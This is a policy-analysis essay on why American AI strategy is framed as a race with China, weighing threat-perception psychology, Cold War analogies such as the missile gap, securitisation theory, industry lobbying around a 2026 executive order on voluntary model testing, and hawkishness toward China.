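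The new force will provide a better test. It has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says it should also examine how companies report AI incidents. Clayton's mandate on the force therefore includes accidents at American companies, which his intelligence post does not clearly cover. The mission explanation will look stronger if his report is still mostly about foreign states, whereas serious attention to accidents at home would show that a president's instructions are enough to change what an intelligence chief treats as a threat.

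## Do habits of threat perception explain it?

Habits of threat perception probably explain part of the race framing, especially its Cold War analogies and its focus on dangers from an enemy. They explain less well why the framing differs between countries and changed after 2023, since officials everywhere have much the same psychology. They are also hard to distinguish from sensible caution, because an official who can't see what a rival is doing may prepare for the worst without expecting it.

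### Dangers with an enemy behind them

People react more strongly to harm that someone intends. In 2008 the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner gave volunteers electric shocks. Some believed that a partner in another room had chosen to shock them, while others believed the partner didn't know about the shocks. The shocks were the same, but the volunteers who thought they were deliberate felt more pain and didn't get used to them as the others did. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found in 2013 that people also overestimate the damage done by deliberate harm, even when offered money for accuracy. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has argued that global warming alarms people less than terrorism partly because nobody intends it.

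People more easily see an enemy in a Chinese laboratory that overtakes an American one than in a badly trained model, even if the model does enormous damage. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligent system would not have to hate people to harm them, and quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam. If this habit drives the framing, we would expect officials to worry most about rival states, then about criminals and terrorists who use AI, and least about systems that go wrong by themselves. American documents since 2025 roughly follow this order.

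*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 statements by government agencies, scientific organisations and the media, describes a similar divide. Some statements name adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks and recommend prevention through ordinary regulation. But the sample is small, and the pattern doesn't show that naming an enemy causes the alarm.

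Governments also don't need an enemy with hostile intent to respond strongly to a threat, and such an enemy doesn't always provoke a strong response. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of a widely read essay on the AI race, points out that governments confined people to their homes because of COVID-19, which had no intentions. It adds that white nationalist terrorism in the United States never led to as much surveillance as Islamic terrorism did, although both involved people planning attacks. Foreignness may matter as much as intent, and the missions of intelligence agencies would produce the same focus on foreign enemies.

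### Assuming the worst, and assuming they are like us

The political scientist Robert Jervis described common errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders tend to overestimate how hostile other governments are and how planned and coordinated those governments' actions are. They also interpret new information to fit what they already believe, so a rival's conciliatory step can look like a trick.

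The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes Jervis's point about coordination. It argues that Washington often sees Chinese AI as a single state-directed project, when the companies have quite different commercial aims. For example, Alibaba released its models openly to sell cloud services, while DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. Yet the piece may overrate China even though it opposes the race framing. It puts the American lead at only two to three months, less than most of the measured estimates from 2026.

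"Mirror-imaging" is intelligence analysts' term for assuming that rivals want what we want. An American who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will readily assume that Beijing expects this too and is working towards it. Public evidence for such a Chinese plan is thin, so mirror-imaging is a plausible reason many Americans believe in it. But the habit can also make people complacent. An official who thinks AGI is decades away may assume that Chinese leaders agree, and miss a real programme.

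### The bomb and Sputnik

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the best-known study of how leaders use historical comparisons, Yuen Foong Khong examined whether analogies affect decisions or only help to justify them. He used declassified records and interviews to study President Lyndon Johnson's decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send in ground troops in 1965. Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had saved the South but had brought China into the war by advancing too far north. That comparison favoured intervening while avoiding the harshest options, which is what Johnson did. A general wish to stop communism would explain why he intervened, but not why he chose those measures.

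The same test gives mixed results for AI. The US-China commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" passes it, because the commissioners proposed the kind of crash programme that built the bomb. The Sputnik comparison does worse. After the Soviet satellite of 1957, the United States created NASA and spent heavily on science and education. After DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment", Trump's AI adviser called for deregulation, which the administration had already begun. The AI Action Plan says America must win the AI race "just like" the space race, but much of its programme consists of removing rules. In these two cases, the analogy seems to have added urgency to a policy officials already wanted.

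The atomic bomb is a misleading model for AI in one important way, because a country either has a bomb or doesn't, whereas AI improves by degrees. The Cipher Brief argues that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage to the country that reaches it, though people who expect AI to automate its own development disagree.

Nuclear history can also support the hazard framing. Hatz found that researchers use it to argue for international inspectors, shared laboratories and limits on advanced chips. One study in her review describes 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when influential Americans seriously considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. The Cipher Brief warns against refighting the Cold War but recommends that era's arms control agreements as a model. The European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law instead, which leads naturally to questions about defects and harm. Habit can explain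 why officials reason from the past, but not why Americans so often choose races from the many analogies available.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on the R-7, a rocket it had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after the first ones entered service, and 500 within two or three years. By August 1960 the agencies no longer agreed. The Air Force predicted 200 missiles by mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50.

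In August 1960, the Corona spy satellites began to photograph Soviet territory on a scale that earlier spy planes could not match. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was about four.

Analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want that many. They were mirror-imaging and reasoning from the worst case. The R-7 intercontinental missile was clumsy and slow to fuel, and Soviet leaders preferred to build shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe while their engineers designed a better replacement. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

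Several groups gained from the error. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. The Air Force, which gave the highest estimates, wanted more missiles and bombers, and its contractors wanted to build them. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from the U-2 spy plane, but he did not want to reveal the secret flights to prove his point. A shared habit of fearing the worst would not explain why the Air Force's figure was four times the Navy's, which suggests that budgets mattered as well as psychology.

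The build-up continued after the correction. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up missile production. That October, the Pentagon announced that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. The country later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara acknowledged in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

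In 1958, analysts knew that the Soviet Union had an intercontinental rocket but misjudged what its leaders planned to do with it. The closest parallel today is the dispute over whether Beijing means to race to superintelligence. Evaluators can measure how good Chinese models are, but they can't infer from this what Chinese leaders want to build next.

Research on threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, gives further reasons to look beyond psychology. In a 2004 study of the Iraq War, Chaim Kaufmann argued that the White House could exaggerate Iraq's weapons programmes because it controlled secret intelligence and the public trusted presidents on foreign policy. *Against Aschenbrenner* gives the example of Edward Teller, a physicist who helped win acceptance for false claims about Soviet capabilities during the missile defence debates of the 1980s. Rendall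 and colleagues suspect that some promoters of the AI race believe what they say and others exaggerate deliberately, though both groups' public statements would look much the same.

### Underestimated rivals

American officials have also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, before everyone in the agency had heard about the test, CIA analysts repeated the forecast. President Harry Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later. The analysts had underrated Soviet industry and science, and had not known how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project.

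Analysts made this kind of error again after the missile gap. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American defence secretaries had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the later 1960s. The secretaries may have been trying not to repeat the exaggeration of 1958. The surprise at DeepSeek's R1 also came from underestimating a rival.

Jervis's claim that people fit new information to old beliefs can explain both overestimates and underestimates of a threat. That makes it more realistic than a theory of constant exaggeration, but less useful here, because it predicts only that officials will be slow to change their minds, not whether they will overrate or underrate China.

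### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation theory starts from the fact that governments don't treat every deadly problem as a security threat. *Against Aschenbrenner* gives the example of a power station near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the station, but if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

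Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in a 1998 book. In this theory, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, usually the state, and calls for measures that normal politics would not allow. If the relevant audience accepts this, the issue becomes a matter of security. The theory is about how people come to treat a danger as urgent, whether or not it is real.

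*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a clear attempt to do this for AI. He argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that America had to win. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI's threat to humanity. Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner did discuss the danger of losing control of AI. But he asked readers to protect the United States and its allies first, and named China as the main threat to them.

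### Sears's ten cases

Scholars call it macrosecuritisation when speakers ask governments to protect all humanity in this way. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why it so often fails. He focused on dangers that humans create and that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction, a category he defined in *Existential security* (Sears 2020). In his doctoral thesis, he compared ten attempts to have such dangers treated as security threats. For each attempt, he asked whether the great powers agreed that the danger threatened everyone and took priority over their other concerns, and whether they did enough about it.

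*Against Aschenbrenner* counts four of the ten cases as full or partial successes: the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause), the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The six failures were international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI. In the failures, Sears found that great powers put national survival and rivalry ahead of humanity's survival, and that they feared losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons.

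Sears's failure rate depends on how one counts the attempts. Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023) questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It also suggests adding the agreement to limit missile defences as a success. With both changes, seven of eleven attempts failed. If biological weapons remain a success, missile defences are added, and global warming and the climate emergency count as one case, five of ten failed. Sears finished his thesis before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, so he could not consider the declaration that China and the United States both backed there.

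Rivalry alone can't explain why some agreements succeeded and others failed, because several succeeded during the Cold War. Agreements may have worked when the great powers had to give up little. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly limited other countries' weapons, and industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer far more easily than it could replace coal and oil. Aschenbrenner makes a related argument against relying on an AI safety treaty. He thinks governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake, and would be tempted to break out of the treaty. If he is right, describing AI differently would achieve little unless governments' incentives also changed.

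Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer an explanation that has more to do with time. They concluded from the 1940s debate on atomic energy and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992 that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or see them as a permanent part of life. A threat seen this way is less likely to prompt emergency action than a rival's next missile test.

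### How the bomb became permanent

Matthew Rendall takes up Sears's argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of why governments built and kept nuclear weapons. His summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons.

When the bomb was new, leaders did not agree that it threatened everyone. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology has become hard to control by the time people understand its effects.

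The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the worst war far more destructive. If, for illustration, the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, it would be about 4% over a four-year presidential term but 63% over a century. A president might therefore reasonably expect to leave office before deterrence fails. Rendall argues that each generation receives most of the benefits of deterrence and passes much of the risk to later ones.

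The surveys he cites fit this account. Many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. Researchers in the 1980s found that people considered it a worry for the distant future, or something they could do nothing about. Nuclear war involves an obvious enemy, so the lack of an enemy can't be the only reason people neglect catastrophes.

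Rendall suggests, more tentatively, that AI might follow the same path. Many people expect the danger from superintelligence to pass once researchers learn to control it, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons lasts as long as the weapons do. Rendall doubts that control would be a single achievement or that it would necessarily last. If he is right, each new model might look safe enough to build even though the combined risk from many models was high.

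### Habit or caution?

Preparing for an unlikely threat can be rational. Suppose that preparing for a race with China would cause harm O if China isn't racing, and failing to prepare would cause harm U if it is. An official should prepare whenever the chance that China is racing is greater than O/(O + U). If U is five times O, that threshold is about 17%, so an official who thinks there is a 20% chance should prepare, even though she believes China is probably not racing. An outsider may think she is inflating the threat.

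The answer changes if her preparations could push China into a race, a problem known as the security dilemma. If this doubles the harm of preparing needlessly, the threshold rises to about 29% and she should hold back. Careful officials would therefore include their rival's likely response when weighing the harm of preparing, which the missile planners of 1961 mostly failed to do.

They would also apply the same reasoning to other unlikely but very costly dangers. American strategies have treated a possible Chinese lead this way much more readily than loss of control. That imbalance is the best evidence that something other than caution explains the strategies, unless officials believe that the chance of losing control is too uncertain to estimate. Some officials may fear defeat more than loss of control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall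 the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

But agency missions or politics could also explain the imbalance. British officials had the same psychology but chose the hazard framing in 2023, and the American framing changed between 2023 and 2025 much faster than habits of mind do. Khong could separate reasoning from salesmanship only because he had the Johnson administration's private records. Doing the same for AI would require officials' internal estimates of the chance that China is racing, and a record of whether they changed those estimates in response to new evidence.

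## How far has the AI industry shaped it?

The AI industry amplified the race framing and used it to argue for policies that suited its business, but did not invent it. The industry probably contributed most to one version, the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate everyone else. That belief reached the Biden White House from AI companies and from researchers and funders close to them.

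If the AI industry were the main cause of the race language, companies should have used it before officials did, and officials should have softened it when company leaders asked to slow down. It should also be weaker in countries without a leading AI company. The first prediction is only partly true, events in 2026 were evidence against the second, and Britain fits the third.

### Who made the argument first

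The fullest account of the industry's role is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how technology companies and investors have used the story of a race with China to seek widely different policies, including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. In a companion article in Transformer, Liu accepts that some people who tell the story believe it, while others want contracts, looser rules or a return on their investments.

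This kind of tracing can show that a company made an argument and that officials later acted on it, but not what the officials would have done without it. Hashim and Liu both have ties to Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it funds the centre where Liu worked as a journalist. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it is also one of the influences on American policy that the article describes, as the article discloses.

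Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its AI development plan. Some companies used those fears early. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The account relies on officials' memories, but no good public evidence of the Chinese project has appeared since.

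At least one executive was using China as a general argument against regulation years before chatbots became a political issue. In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data. His notes, which a photographer captured and the AI Now Institute quotes, included an answer to any suggestion of breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He also told the senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

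By 2019, officials and technology companies were each using the AI race to persuade the other. In 2018 Google had decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage because its employees had protested. In February 2019 Trump signed an order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and later that year Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces.

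### How companies reach officials

Lobbying is the industry's most obvious channel of influence. *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists work on AI. A blog post, cainhillier's *Capitol Hill Climbing* (2026), puts the federal lobbying of eight large technology companies at $71 million in 2025. Neither figure is evidence of what the lobbyists said about China, and hospitals, banks and film studios also lobby on AI.

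Congressional testimony is more informative because it is public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described countries as hostile competitors and linked American values to unrestricted development. Several senators then made the same link. This is some of the best evidence that the industry's language spread to politicians, though senators who already distrusted China would have needed little persuading. The companies' message was also not entirely consistent, since at the first hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

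Advisory commissions give executives a more formal role. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google were members. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several members' companies stood to gain from the extra spending and closer ties. But Congress had already framed AI as a race when it told the commission to consider American competitiveness and how to keep a technological advantage.

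Many of Trump's AI officials came from the industry. According to Transformer, David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. Vice President JD Vance had worked for one of the investor Peter Thiel's funds, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Kratsios worked for Thiel, then in Trump's first White House, then for Scale AI, then for Trump again, so it is hard to tell whether the industry influenced his views or hired him because he already held them.

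Companies also spend money on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own. The money does not all support one side, since Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The spending affects security documents indirectly, because the White House and the agencies write most of them, rather than Congress.

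The link between companies' talk of an AI race and their income is clearest in defence. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The chief executives of both companies had urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. Between 2021 and 2024, the Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. Military commanders had their own reasons to want the money, so the increase does not show how much influence the companies had.

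### What companies asked for

In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal. It gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to let companies train models on copyrighted work. The copyright proposal would have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, but it had some connection to China, because OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use the same material without permission.

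The timing suggests that OpenAI was adopting the government's language. In January, Trump had ordered officials to pursue "global AI dominance". When the White House invited comments in February, it asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so companies that wanted to be heard had good reason to answer in the same terms.

The finished plan also met some requests from companies that disagreed with one another. It included the faster data centre construction and government adoption that OpenAI wanted, and the security testing and stricter enforcement of export controls that Anthropic had requested. It did not address copyright.

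Companies also cited competition with China when opposing state regulation. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft notes that opponents also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not include China among his reasons. The industry was also divided over the bill, which Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had supported.

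### The order of May and June 2026

The executive order that Trump postponed on 21 May 2026 and signed on 2 June offers the closest view of industry influence. After Mythos, officials spent weeks designing a scheme under which companies could volunteer their most capable models for government testing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it.

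On the morning of the ceremony, Sacks phoned Trump. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he objected that voluntary testing could become compulsory licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. The White House called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Press accounts differ on who else was involved. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks swayed the White House, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk says he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta says the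 same of Zuckerberg. The reports that Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied rely on unnamed sources, so Sacks's role is better established than theirs.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios's sources put the delay down to the fact that he "just hates regulation". But many of his supporters wanted regulation. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety testing. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its poll should be treated with some caution, but a president mainly interested in pleasing his voters would probably have signed.

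The signed order is nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*; Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

| | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
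| Lead agency for classified tests | NSA | NSA |
| Home of the new clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Treasury |

Some reports gave Sacks credit for more than this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says that he secured the shorter window and a voluntary framework, and that he and an economic official pushed for the ban on licensing. However, the May draft was already voluntary and contained the ban. He may have won those points earlier, but the only clear change after his call was the cut in the window from 90 days to 30. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14 days, so they got only part of what they wanted.

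The length of the window was a real issue because, if Chinese models are four to nine months behind, a 90-day delay could use up between a third and three quarters of the American lead in released products. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept this drawback but think the security gain would outweigh it. The delay would also have been less damaging than those figures suggest, because companies could have continued their research while they waited, or declined to take part.

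*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as evidence that technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the White House. Those who objected had won a concession on a voluntary scheme. The analysis also notes that most leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order might change little in practice.

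The lobbyists did not need to change how the government described AI. Both versions of the order open by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Officials who wanted the testing scheme had put it in an order that already described AI as a race. The lobbying affected what the government did about a hazard, and the lobbyists could use the race framing to make an argument that the president already accepted.

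### Funders who fear catastrophe

Some of the people who promoted competition with China worried more about AI than about regulation. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave grants to reduce global catastrophic risks. It funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that influenced Biden's AI policy. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

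In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the key work came from several people who had overlapped at the Georgetown centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that the idea of using computing power as a choke point first became popular among people working on AI alignment. He traces part of it to early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

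People who fear AI can support a race policy because a country with a long lead has time to stop and test its models, while a country with a rival close behind may feel that it doesn't. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that allied democracies expand their AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer a share of the benefits to authoritarian countries that adopted democracy, and back this offer with superior AI-enhanced armed forces.

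The Internet Governance Project (2026) calls it incoherent to combine safety arguments with competition against China, because limiting dangerous models would require cooperation with the country Anthropic wants to deprive of chips. The two aims are in tension, but the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with it.

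Commercial interest explains this group less well than it explains the lobbying against SB 1047. Open Philanthropy had no products to protect. Anthropic does have products, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but its founders worried about catastrophic risk before they had a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness" in 2024. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and by 2026 it reportedly managed over $1.5 billion. That gives him a financial reason to keep making the argument, though he made it before he had the fund.

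### Companies that disagree

Nvidia and Anthropic cite the race with China to argue for opposite policies on chip exports, as they did after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia sells chips and wants looser controls, while Anthropic buys chips, competes with Chinese models and wants tighter ones. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has resisted stricter controls. Each company's position on chips fits its business, so commercial interest is a good guide to the China policy it wants.

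Beyond commercial interest, the likeliest reason such different companies all argue in terms of China is that it persuades policymakers. Responsible Statecraft reports that Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz has claimed that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China. He may exaggerate his own persuasiveness, but Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who is critical of the race story, also says that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it through Washington. This can only work with officials who already worry about China, which suggests that the companies are mostly using a fear they did not create.

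In 2026 some employees and executives of AI companies publicly asked for slower development. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Altman and Musk endorsed it. The plan might also suit companies that are already ahead, since an agreed pace would make it harder for others to catch up.

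If these executives controlled Washington's language, that language should have changed that autumn. Instead Trump refused to slow down, and that month he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. The test is imperfect because the industry was still divided, so the president could find support there for continuing to race. In August Zuckerberg had stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and companies that sell chips or data centres had little reason to want a slowdown. But Trump still overruled the heads of several leading laboratories, which would be strange if the race framing came mainly from them.

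### Created, amplified or borrowed?

Without AI companies, American strategies would probably still have treated Chinese AI as military and industrial competition. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy and Trump's 2019 order both made leadership in AI a national aim when OpenAI was a small laboratory with no commercial product. Companies have since amplified the race framing through public warnings. They gave politicians figures, slogans and witnesses, and repeated the argument whenever a legislature considered a new rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz making almost exactly the same argument, that America should beat China by out-innovating it and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

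Official documents from before 2020 mostly treated AI as a set of useful military and economic tools. The idea that one country could gain decisive and permanent dominance by reaching AGI came largely from AI researchers, their funders and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, yet they still framed AI as a race. The belief that AGI is near was the part of the framing that owed most to the AI laboratories, and it proved replaceable. The contest with China survived a change of president, a change of favoured companies and a reversal of policy on regulation.

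## How much comes from hawkishness toward China?

Hawkishness toward China explains where the race framing came from better than it explains why the framing has lasted. American officials came to see China as a rival in technology generally, and they applied that view to AI. But since 2025 the White House has kept talking about winning the race while selling China advanced chips, restricting them again and courting its president. At least in the White House, the race language no longer depends on how hostile policy toward China is.

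### From trading partner to rival

For decades, presidents of both parties expected trade to draw China into an American-led order and make the country freer. Phenomenal World traces this view from Richard Nixon to Barack Obama, who hoped to write the Asia-Pacific region's trade rules through the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Trump withdrew from that agreement in January 2017. That December, his National Security Strategy said that China and Russia "challenge American power, influence, and interests". AI was a small part of the document, which listed it with gene editing and nanotechnology among the technologies in which the United States should keep its advantage.

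Biden's officials kept this approach. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and named computing, biotechnology and clean energy. The administration restricted chip exports to China three weeks later. Officials therefore had the goal, and their main policy for pursuing it, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

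If AI is treated as a race because of hawkishness toward China, other technologies should be treated the same way, and biotechnology is. In April 2025, a commission created by Congress called for at least $15 billion over five years to stop China from pulling ahead in biotechnology, even though engineered pathogens are among the oldest examples of a catastrophic hazard.

But suspicion of China doesn't always stop policymakers from addressing AI's hazards. The European Union passed its AI Act even though it had also decided to reduce its dependence on China, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had warned about links between Chinese companies and the army. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the strongest China hawks in Congress, proposed a ban on AI cooperation with China in January 2025. Eight months later, he and a Democratic colleague proposed mandatory federal testing of the most advanced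 models, including tests for loss of control.

### What China does for a bill

Measures against China win large majorities in Congress. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create its Select Committee on China. In March 2024 it voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose the American market. That September, Republican leaders held a "China Week" in which the House passed about two dozen China-related bills, though few became law before that Congress ended.

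These votes are evidence that tough measures are popular, but not that mentioning China helps an unrelated bill. The best example of such help is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories. Phenomenal World argues that after Biden failed to pass much of his social programme, he found that rivalry with China could still justify large public spending. Seventeen Republican senators voted for the act. A chip shortage during the pandemic, which had stopped production at American car plants, gave them another reason to support it.

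A more recent example is weaker. When Trump signed a law in December 2026 to speed up permits for energy projects, he presented it as a way to compete with China, which he said had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while America had built one. But *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) also describes provisions to protect households from the cost of powering data centres, which may have won more votes.

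Arguments about competition with China can also fail completely. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and his allies tried to stop states from regulating AI, partly on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would help China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Later that year, Senator Jim Banks proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before companies could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to strip the act from the annual defence bill. Arguments about China are evidently not enough when the president opposes a measure.

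Disagreeing with the China hawks seems to have been risky in early 2025. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company that commented on the coming AI Action Plan suggested letting China have leading American chips, although Nvidia could have earned billions of dollars from such sales. But the risk fell once Trump agreed with the dissenters. Most Republicans stayed quiet when he approved more powerful chips for China in December 2025, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. They became much more outspoken in November 2026, after a spy scandal involving Nvidia and heavy losses in the midterm elections. For many of them, disagreeing with Trump had apparently been riskier than looking soft on China.

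### Voters want a lead and rules

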